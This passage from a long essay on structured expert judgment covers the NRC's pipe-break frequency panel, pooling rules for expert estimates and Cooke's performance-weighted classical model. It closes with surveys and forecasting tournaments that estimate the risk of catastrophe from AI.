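| Ratio of illness rates, under 45 to ages 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Overall, 69% of the ranges contained the answer. The NRC noted that people did better on ratios of illness rates than on the rates themselves. This supports the decision to ask about ratios, but only weakly, because the best score came on the population question, which asked for a plain number.

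The staff had to decide whether and how to correct ranges that were probably too narrow. Correcting all of them has a drastic effect when the ranges are already wide. Suppose an expert's 90% range extends a factor of 100 either side of the median, but such ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Widening a lognormal distribution to correct for this multiplies its mean by more than 50, even if the analyst cuts off the top 0.1%, as the staff did. The staff considered the increases from correcting every range unsupportable, so they widened only the distributions of experts whose ranges were relatively narrow, which raised the mean and the 95% quantile modestly.

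Brothers doubted that any correction was appropriate. People who do badly on almanac questions may do well in their own field. He also cited a textbook claim that specialists practised at estimating probabilities are not overconfident. But the experts who assessed the reliability of space systems gave ranges that were far too narrow, even though they were working in their own field.

I doubt the correction for a different reason. An expert whose range is narrower than her colleagues' may know more than they do. And if the whole panel is overconfident, widening the narrowest ranges still leaves the group's range too narrow.

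### What the panel estimated

The table gives the group's estimates for pressurized water reactors at about 25 years of age, the fleet average at the time.

| Break at least this wide | 5% quantile | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 690 | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 |
| 1⅝ inches | 7.6 | 140 | 640 | 2,400 |
| 3 inches | 0.21 | 3.4 | 16 | 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.014 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
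| 14 inches | 0.00041 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 31 inches | 0.000035 | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

*Breaks per million years of one plant's life.*

The mean estimate for the smallest class is about 1 in 140 per year. For the largest, it is about 1 in 34 million, with a 90% range from about 1 in 29 billion to 1 in 12 million. The top of the 90% range is 33 times the bottom for the smallest class and about 2,300 times the bottom for the largest. As one would expect, the experts were therefore much less sure about the rarer events, a pattern the earthquake studies had not shown.

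Operating records provide a check only on the smallest class. They show a rate of about 1 such accident in 280 years, half the panel's mean, and most of the recorded accidents were ruptured tubes in steam generators. For the other small breaks, the panel's mean was about five times the recorded rate, which the NRC attributes to the experts' concern about a form of corrosion cracking that had recently appeared. The panellists knew these records and many had started from them, so the rough agreement is only a weak test of the panel's estimates.

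No operating record could test the panel's figure for the largest class. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *DEGB Technical Assessment* (2026), the United States and France have together accumulated 7,385 reactor-years. The absence of a break of this kind in that time rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 2,500 per year, a limit over 10,000 times the panel's mean. The better argument for a very low figure is physical. The laboratory points out that cracks in these ductile steels grow stably, which is incompatible with a pipe suddenly coming apart.

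The figure also excludes breaks caused by earthquakes, severe water hammer (a violent pressure surge in a pipe) or deliberate rule-breaking at plants, which the panel did not consider. Studies from the 1980s put the median frequency of a complete break from crack growth at less than 1 in a trillion per year for one manufacturer's plants. For breaks caused when an earthquake makes another component fail, such as a steam generator's supports, however, the medians ranged up to 6 in a million. If the upper figure is right for even a few plants, earthquakes are a far greater danger to their largest pipes than anything the panel assessed. The NRC commissioned a separate study of earthquakes for this reason.

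### One set of answers, several results

The panellists mostly agreed on the main threats to the pipes, including welds, fatigue and corrosion cracking. But their frequency estimates for the same class could differ by several orders of magnitude. For the group estimates in the table, the staff took separate geometric means of the experts' medians, means and quantiles.

The NRC also tried taking arithmetic means of the same figures, and averaging the experts' whole distributions (a mixture), as NUREG-1150 had done. Both methods gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles. The NRC found that the choice of pooling rule affected the results more than the shape of the distributions, the correlations between answers or the treatment of overconfidence.

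Brothers illustrated the effect of an outlier with five made-up experts who all estimated a frequency close to 1 in a million and a sixth who disagreed.

| Sixth expert's answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per million | 17.5 per million | 2.25 per million |
| 10 per million | 2.55 per million | 1.53 per million |
| 0.01 per million | 0.88 per million | 0.48 per million |

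The staff's baseline of once in 100,000 years is 10 per million, so in the first row, whether the break counts as rare enough depends on the pooling rule. If the sixth expert had answered one in a trillion, a figure a fracture model could easily produce, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.1 per million.

Pooling quantiles geometrically also hides disagreement. Suppose one expert's median is 1 in a billion and another's is 1 in a million, and each gives a 90% range of a factor of ten either way. The pooled range runs from about 3 in a billion to 3 in 10 million, which excludes both medians. An equal mixture of the two distributions has a 90% range from about 1.7 in 10 billion to 6 in a million, and its mean is 16 times that of the geometric pool. The NRC reported the disagreement separately, as confidence bounds up to three orders of magnitude wide, but a reader who uses only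 the ranges in the main table will miss it.

The staff defended the geometric mean by saying they wanted a result close to a group consensus. It was near the median of the experts' estimates, no extreme estimate dominated it, and the results generally agreed with operating experience and earlier studies. Agreement with operating experience is weak support for the geometric mean, though, because the records cover only the smallest breaks, where the experts differed least and any method of combining their estimates would give a similar answer.

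Brothers thought the choice was a reasonable compromise and that no rule suits every case. He argued that a simple average is appropriate only if all the panellists are equally expert on each question, which was doubtful here. But the geometric mean also weights the panellists equally. If some know more than others, the remedy would be to find out which ones. He also wrote that the lower estimate would save needless costs, assuming that the outlier was an anomaly. That assumption is disputed, and choosing a pooling formula cannot show that it is true. When nobody knows which expert is right, I think the mixture is the better basis for a mean that a regulator will compare with a safety limit.

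The NRC left users to choose a set of estimates according to the application, and declined to recommend its main table or any other set for all purposes. This is candid, but it leaves the hardest decision to people who may have less information. In the same year, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (2008), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, presented two ways to turn the panel's results into inputs for the NRC's risk models. Both differed from the method in an earlier report.

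### How much margin to add

In November 2004, the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety questioned the staff about a draft of the report (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee*, 2004). George Apostolakis, who had also served on the SSHAC committee, chaired the meeting. He pointed out that new studies kept changing the frequencies every few years, and asked how the staff could expect the draft's frequencies to stay stable for about 15 years. He argued that this history added uncertainty beyond what the experts had expressed, and that nobody could really quantify it.

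Robert Tregoning, who led the study with Lee Abramson, replied that this was only the third major evaluation and he hoped someone would improve on it in five or ten years. Apostolakis still had a fair point, because the panel's mean for medium-sized breaks in pressurized water reactors was about 20 times the estimate published in 1999. Another member, Graham Wallis, called expert elicitation a necessary evil and warned that "you can't really make data out of nothing".

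Apostolakis asked how much margin the regulator should add. Abramson answered that the study was meant to give the best estimate with its uncertainty, and that any extra margin was a separate decision for the regulator. This separation is sensible because if experts quietly add their own safety margins, no one else can see how large those margins are.

The staff had already added a large margin. On the group estimates above, the break expected once in 100,000 years is roughly 3.5 inches wide using the mean, or 6 inches using the 95% quantile. For pressurized water reactors, the staff proposed 14 inches. The NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025), a set of staff slides, explains that the staff started from conservative versions of the panel's results and also considered operating experience, the layout of the pipes and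 the stability of the rules. The largest surge lines are 14 inches wide, and the next larger pipes are the main coolant pipes, at 22 inches or more. The group's mean for a break of at least 14 inches is 1 in 5 million per year, one-fiftieth of the baseline. With a margin that large, the choice between pooling rules mattered much less for the final decision.

### What became of the rule

The NRC proposed the new rule in 2005 as a voluntary alternative to the old one and issued a revised version in 2009. According to the NRC's *Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Redefinition* (2020), the staff sent a final draft to the commissioners in December 2010, but asked to withdraw it after the Fukushima accident three months later. They planned to resubmit it, but in January 2016 they put it on a list of work to drop, and the NRC (2016) formally discontinued it that year.

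The NRC has since revived the idea as part of a rule on more highly enriched fuel, which it then merged into a much larger overhaul of reactor licensing. It proposed the overhaul on 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A draft guide, the NRC's *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size*, describes how an owner could show that the general limit applies to a particular plant. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, listed 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

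If the rule takes effect, it will rest partly on judgments more than twenty years old. The panel's "current" estimates were for reactors averaging 25 years old, and most American reactors have now passed 40. For 40-year-old plants, the panel estimated a mean frequency for the largest break about 2.6 times higher, at 1 in 13 million per year. It expected a further rise by 60 years, mainly because new kinds of ageing might appear. The NRC also warned that the estimates assume plants will keep operating much as they had, and that large increases in power could undermine the estimates.

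## Weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

The pipe-break panel practised on questions about the health of older men, and its members' answers were then weighted equally. NUREG-1150 had also used equal weights, and the SSHAC committee objected to fixing weights by formula. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, thought that weights should depend on performance, and in the late 1980s he and his colleagues developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Nuclear regulators collected answers to such questions on a large scale in the 1990s, but published their results with equal weights.

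### The joint study of accident consequences

A full risk assessment ends with the consequences of a release: how far the radioactivity drifts, how much of it gets into food, and how many people fall ill. By 1990 the NRC had a computer code for estimating these consequences, MACCS, and the European Commission had its own, COSYMA. In earlier uncertainty studies, the codes' developers had mostly supplied the input ranges themselves. In 1991 the two bodies started a joint project to get the ranges from specialists.

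*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) reports that selection committees chose 68 experts. Eight panels covered subjects from atmospheric dispersion to cancer, and a ninth, run by the Europeans alone, covered countermeasures. Each panel had six to ten members. The panels had about 2,000 questions between them, including 505 for the panel on radioactive material deposited on the ground, so the workload was no lighter than in NUREG-1150.

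The procedure built on the one used in NUREG-1150. Most panels first met to explain their approaches to each other without revealing any numbers. Each expert then gave, in a private interview, 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity.

The organisers asked only about quantities that someone could in principle measure. Many inputs to the codes are instead coefficients that make an equation fit the data, and an expert who doesn't believe the equation has no opinion about its coefficients. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report that the institutes behind the models of radioactivity in soil, plants and animals could not supply any expert who could state the uncertainty in the models' transfer coefficients. But experts could estimate, for example, what fraction of the strontium in soil would be unavailable to plants after one year and after three. The analysts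 then found coefficient distributions that would reproduce such answers.

Asking about measurable quantities also makes calibration questions easier to find, because someone has often measured something similar. One panel assessed how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces such as grass, for specific combinations of particle size, wind and surface. The calibration questions used speeds that researchers had measured under slightly different conditions. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), the project's manual, suggests looking for unpublished measurements at a more convenient scale, such as a shorter distance or a lower temperature, and recommends 10 to 30 calibration questions.

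A later American study of food poisoning, for example, told 48 experts that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for *Salmonella* in 2016, and asked how many were positive (the answer was 200).

Goossens and colleagues say only that the joint study chose equal weights for "programmatic reasons", and they concede that this made some distributions wide. For one set of quantities, describing how deposited material gets back into the air, the combined ranges spanned a factor of more than 10,000. Cooke and Goossens explain that the sponsors had wanted the panels to include different stakeholder groups equally, and equal weights preserved that balance. They call this political consensus. The classical model aims instead at what they call rational consensus, in which the parties agree on a scoring method before they see its results. Anyone who then rejects the result has to show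 what was wrong with the method.

### How the classical model scores accuracy

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the 95% quantile. The expected shares are therefore p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how many true values fell into each bin, which gives the observed shares s, and calculates the relative information of s with respect to p:

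I(s, p) = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> ln(s<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>)

I(s, p) is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N questions are independent, then 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with that distribution is at least as large as the expert's value of 2N × I(s, p). A low score means a match this poor would be very unlikely if the probabilities were right.

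Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall into the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 83% of the time. The table compares this result with four others.

| True values in each bin | 2N × I | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
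| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | 7.6 | 0.055 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

The expert in the last row gave ranges that were far too narrow, since six of the ten true values fell outside them. The expert in the row above had only one true value fall outside the ranges, but guessed too low on nine of the ten questions. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because 5% of ten is not a whole number.

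Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into moderate differences in score. In their example, two experts give identical answers to ten questions except for four medians. The expert who gets those four medians exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. This happens because a true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, which makes the first expert's bin counts 1, 6, 2 and 1. The chi-square approximation is also poor with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

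### Information and weights

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving ranges so wide that they say almost nothing. The classical model therefore also scores information, which measures how concentrated a distribution is compared with one spread evenly over the whole range of plausible answers. For each question, the score is

Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> ln(p<sub>k</sub> / r<sub>k</sub>)

where p<sub>k</sub> is again the probability of bin k and r<sub>k</sub> is the share of the range that the bin covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true value, if that lies further out), plus 10% at each end. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. The expert's overall information score is the average over the questions.

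If the answer is a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15 for information. Another with 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score in this case. But an expert with a wide range can score just as high. Hanea and Nane point out that quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

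An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy × information if the accuracy score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. In an invented panel, expert A scores 0.83 for accuracy and 0.55 for information, B scores 0.39 and 1.15, and C scores 0.0018 and 2. The products are 0.46, 0.45 and 0.004. Without a cut-off, A and B would each get about half the weight and C less than 1%, although C gave the most informative answers. Accuracy also affects the weights more than information does in real panels. According to Cooke and Goossens, accuracy scores typically vary by four orders of magnitude in a panel of five experts with 20 questions, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

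To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn. Each cut-off gives a different weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst scores that average on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then picks the cut-off whose average has the highest product of accuracy and information scores. In the invented panel, a cut-off of 0.39 would keep A and B, and a cut-off of 0.83 would keep only A. In 15 of the 45 studies done by 2006, one expert received all the weight. A common variant, called item weights, uses each expert's information score for the question being weighted instead of the expert's average information score, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question gets less weight on that question.

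The rule also has to discourage experts from gaming it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.5, cloudy with 0.3 and rainy with 0.2, and that her score is whatever probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Her expected score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if she reports her true beliefs, but 0.5 if she claims to be certain of sun. A strictly proper scoring rule removes this incentive to exaggerate, because she can maximise her expected score only by reporting what she believes. Cooke proved that the classical model's weights have this property in the limit as the number of questions grows. With ten questions it holds only approximately, though an expert would find it hard to work out how to take advantage.

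### What the scores showed in the joint study

Cooke and Goossens later published scores for seven groups of questions from the joint study.

| Subject | Calibration questions | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Information, performance weights | Information, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
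| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Transfer in animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Transfer in soil | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Doses inside the body | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The sponsors published equal-weight distributions. For both types of deposition, these fit the measurements so badly that chance is a very unlikely explanation. In dry deposition, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the combined median. Performance weights fixed this by giving all the weight to one expert. For soil, no weighting helped, since even the best of the four experts scored 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-analysed that panel without finding a satisfactory explanation and attributed the result to bad luck and the small number of experts. That explanation is weak, because a well-calibrated expert would score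 that low only once in 10,000 tries. The questions may have been unsuitable, or the whole field may have held the same mistaken beliefs.

These figures overstate how well the performance weights work, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. If a teacher gives all the weight to the pupil who did best on a test, the weighted answers will do well on that test.

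### Do the weights work on new questions?

The true values of the quantities a study is meant to estimate seldom become known in time to check the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore tested the weights on the calibration questions. They used 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects ranging from ice sheets to Asian carp in Lake Erie. In each study they calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined distribution on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions).

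Performance weights had a higher average product of accuracy and information than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in 26 or more studies would be about 0.001. However, performance weights scored about twice as high as equal weights on information and only about three quarters as high on accuracy.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the test to 49 studies and got much the same result. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, but had a lower average accuracy score on the held-out questions, 0.43 compared with 0.54. Cooke and colleagues call this a modest penalty and note that a perfectly accurate expert should average 0.5.

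The penalty may be larger than it looks, because most studies had only two or three questions in each test set. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.55 on so few questions. If misses fall evenly on both sides, an average of 0.43 corresponds roughly to 90% ranges that contain the truth three quarters of the time, and 0.54 to ranges that contain it nearly 90% of the time. So performance weights may produce ranges half as wide that miss about twice as often.

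Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two flood barriers may prefer the sharper estimate, while a regulator who wants to know how bad an accident could plausibly be has more reason to prefer the wider range. Because the two scores are multiplied, doubling the information score fully makes up for halving the accuracy score, and there is no mathematical reason why a regulator should accept that trade-off.

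The case for testing experts at all is stronger. About three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had accuracy scores below 0.05. Hanea and Nane found nearly the same share, 73%, among 322 experts in studies from before 2006. Combining experts' answers helps a great deal. Hanea and Nane also scored the equal-weight and performance-weighted combinations from 74 studies on the questions used to set the weights, and only 6.7% fell below 0.05.

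Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts' scores were real or due to chance. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members 1,000 times. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should rank in the top 5% of the shuffled panels' in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies. It did in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences might be due to chance in about a fifth of the studies. The shuffled panels reproduced the worst experts' scores less often than the best experts' scores, so the method may be better at identifying experts to ignore than experts to rely on.

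On the beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such questions, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging whole distributions instead of medians, and rather little came from the weights.

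Averaging the experts' quantiles has a worse effect on the ranges because it hides disagreement. Ranges made this way had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, whereas equally weighted distributions scored that badly in only one. The pipe-break panel's quantiles were combined using geometric means, which is the same as averaging them on a logarithmic scale. Its published ranges are therefore probably too narrow, even if the individual experts were not overconfident.

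### The critics and Cooke's replies

In 2008 Robert Clemen tested whether performance weights would still do better on questions that weren't used to set them. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied the same test to more studies. They found a significant advantage in a sample of 28 and, a year later, no significant difference in a sample of 40.

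Cooke (2013) argued in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the removed question. In his example, two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and their weights are proportional to how well each predicted the tosses so far. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weights and their combined probability of heads is 0.5, which is right for a fair coin. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails drops to 0.32. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the test makes the combination's likelihood about 100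 times too low.

The example is weaker than it looks because it assumes equal numbers of heads and tails, the one result that gives the experts the right weights. A fair coin often produces seven heads and three tails, and the first expert would then get nearly all the weight and predict new tosses badly. Averaged over all the sequences the coin could produce, removing one toss gives a fair estimate of how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. This argument applies to scores added up toss by toss, but the classical model scores all the answers together. The test might therefore still be unfair to the model, and Cooke gives an artificial case in which it is.

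The weights are sensitive to the choice of calibration questions. In the joint study's dispersion panel, removing one of the 23 questions could move one expert's weight from 77% to anywhere between 41% and 100%. With different calibration questions, the published result could have rested mostly on another expert.

Another objection concerned the score itself. Lin and a different co-author scored the experts on each question separately and added up the results, as forecasting tournaments often do. Cooke replied with two imaginary weather forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated, meaning it rains on 5% of the days he gave 5%, 15% of the days he gave 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. She gets the better total score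 although her stated probabilities are wrong, which Cooke counts against such scores. But anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella would rather listen to her, and could easily correct her numbers after a while. The classical model suits cases in which the user has to accept an expert's probabilities as stated because there will be no long record for correcting them.

Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues ran a much larger test, using every possible way of splitting the questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke later found and corrected minor errors in the code. They also report large differences between the scores in one of Lin and Cheng's papers and the scores in the original studies, which could help explain the conflicting results.

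The evidence favours performance weights on Cooke's chosen measure, though much of it comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who have made the data public so other researchers can check it. The benefit in any particular study is less certain. In a San Diego study, performance weights looked clearly better than equal weights on the questions used to set them, but scored less than half as well as equal weights on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke suggest running the held-out test in every study and considering equal weights when performance weights fail it.

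None of these tests shows that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions that matter. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which people's performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field. This supports Brothers' doubt about using such questions to correct the pipe-break panel. Questions from the experts' own field can also be poor tests. In a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated. Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than for later periods, so even in a field with constant feedback, a good score on easy questions may not carry over to harder ones.

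### From the 95% quantile to one in a million

Ten questions are too few to judge even ordinary ranges reliably. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On ten questions, this expert's accuracy score falls below 0.05 only 54% of the time, and the expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. With five questions, the score falls below 0.05 only 36% of the time, and the chance of outscoring the colleague rises to 24%.

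The scores are even weaker evidence of how well an expert judges events they consider extremely unlikely. An expert with no misses in ten questions could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that an expert's one-in-a-thousand limits fail no more than about once in a thousand, an analyst would need about 3,000 questions without a miss, or about three million for one-in-a-million limits.

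In the classical model, experts also don't state their beliefs beyond the 95% quantile. The model instead spreads the last 5% of the probability evenly up to the end of the range. Suppose that an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for some percentage are 40, 50 and 60, and that the panel's lowest and highest answers are 20 and 80. Extending the panel's range by 10% of its width at each end gives a range from 14 to 86. The expert's modeled distribution then puts the chance that the true value exceeds 80 at 1.2%, compared with about 1 in 2.5 million for a normal distribution with the same three quantiles.

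The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 30,000 because the analyst chose a different shape for the tail, although the expert's answers are the same in both cases. No calibration question scored at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles could show which figure is closer to the truth. This mattered less in the joint study, because it aimed to find the main spread of the consequences, but it would matter a great deal in estimating the chance of exceeding a safety limit.

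Asking experts for more extreme quantiles may not help, since it barely widened the business students' ranges. Hanea and Nane also note that experts asked about very small percentages often give 0% as their 5% quantile, although a quantity that can't be negative has no chance of falling below zero. Interviewers can ask for frequencies instead, such as how many cases in a million. If that fails, analysts usually add a tiny number such as 10<sup>−8</sup> so that the software accepts the answer. This is harmless if the other quantiles are around 1%. But if the quantity is a probability of about one in a million and the scale is logarithmic, replacing 10<sup>−8</sup> with 10<sup>−12</sup> would lower the expert's bottom quantile by a factor of 10,000.

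A better approach is to treat the small probability as a quantity with its own range, as the pipe-break panel did with frequencies. The expert then only has to state ordinary quantiles, and analysts could test how well the expert does this by asking about frequencies that are known but unpublished, such as the rate of small leaks at a group of foreign plants.

The difficulty then is extrapolating from small leaks to large breaks. A Dutch study of dikes had the same problem. It tested experts on how well a model had predicted water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, and relied on them for levels above 3.5 metres. Someone who understands the model should have an advantage at both levels. But if some new effect starts at 3 metres, an expert could score well at 2 metres without anticipating it.

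With decomposition, experts estimate the probabilities of the steps that lead to a rare event instead of the probability of the event itself. Each step may be close enough to experience for calibration questions to be informative. Analysts must then model how the steps depend on each other, and Cooke and Goossens thought that eliciting and representing this dependence was perhaps the greatest problem still open. Three independent safety barriers that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail once in a million demands. If one demand in 10,000 comes from a flood that disables all three, the combined rate is about 100 times higher, even if the experts estimated each barrier's failure rate perfectly.

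## Surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Nuclear analysts usually ask experts about the parts of an accident and use a model to calculate the accident's overall probability. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have mostly asked for the overall probability directly, although a few now build step-by-step models.

Many of the figures in the news do not come from a structured procedure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which had only about four years left. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how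 to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Surveys and panels at least ask many people the same question. In a nuclear elicitation, the organisers also train the experts, record the reasons for each answer and state how they will combine the answers. The main studies of AI catastrophe do some of this, but none does all of it as thoroughly as the nuclear panels did.

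### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. They estimated the chances of catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dying within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

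Participants worked in teams over four stages. They shared their forecasts, tried to persuade each other and wrote up their teams' main arguments, but each person made their own forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers also had participants predict each other's forecasts.

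That last task resembles the second stage of a SSHAC elicitation, in which experts estimate what their whole field would say. The tournament's version is easier to check because the other participants answered the question themselves. But it tests how well people know their colleagues' opinions, which could all be wrong about AI.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% (Lohn 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*), while the median AI expert put it at about 3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues 2026) gives 3% as the forecasters' estimate and omits the lower figure. The tournament does not settle which estimate to prefer, because by mid-2025 experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on the 38 questions with known outcomes (Forecasting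 Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

The tournament's forecasts about nuclear weapons differed greatly between catastrophe and extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of extinction, 54 times lower. Among the 13 nuclear experts, the medians were 8% and 0.55%. Forecasters pointed out that a war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and many remote islands, and they disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

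The historical record gave forecasters little help in estimating the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and AI has no comparable record. The bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than 10% of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so forecasters had 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe to work from. Some applied the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That gives an upper limit of about 4% per year, which is compatible with a near-certain catastrophe by 2100. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

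### A concerned group and a sceptical group

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger, and described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides work together to find out why they disagree. According to Lohn, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.25, which was 250 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.001.

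Lohn sometimes calls this event extinction, but Matthews (2024) reports in Vox that the definition also included an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people remain or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The reasons the groups recorded explain some of the gap. Concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use.

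The experts on the NUREG-1150 hot leg panel disagreed about temperatures and timing, which better experiments could narrow down. These two groups disagreed partly about what counts as evidence, so a single experiment is much less likely to bring them to agreement. The factor of 250 also doesn't measure the spread of opinion in the field, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

### The AI Impacts survey

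The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led all four rounds. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the results.

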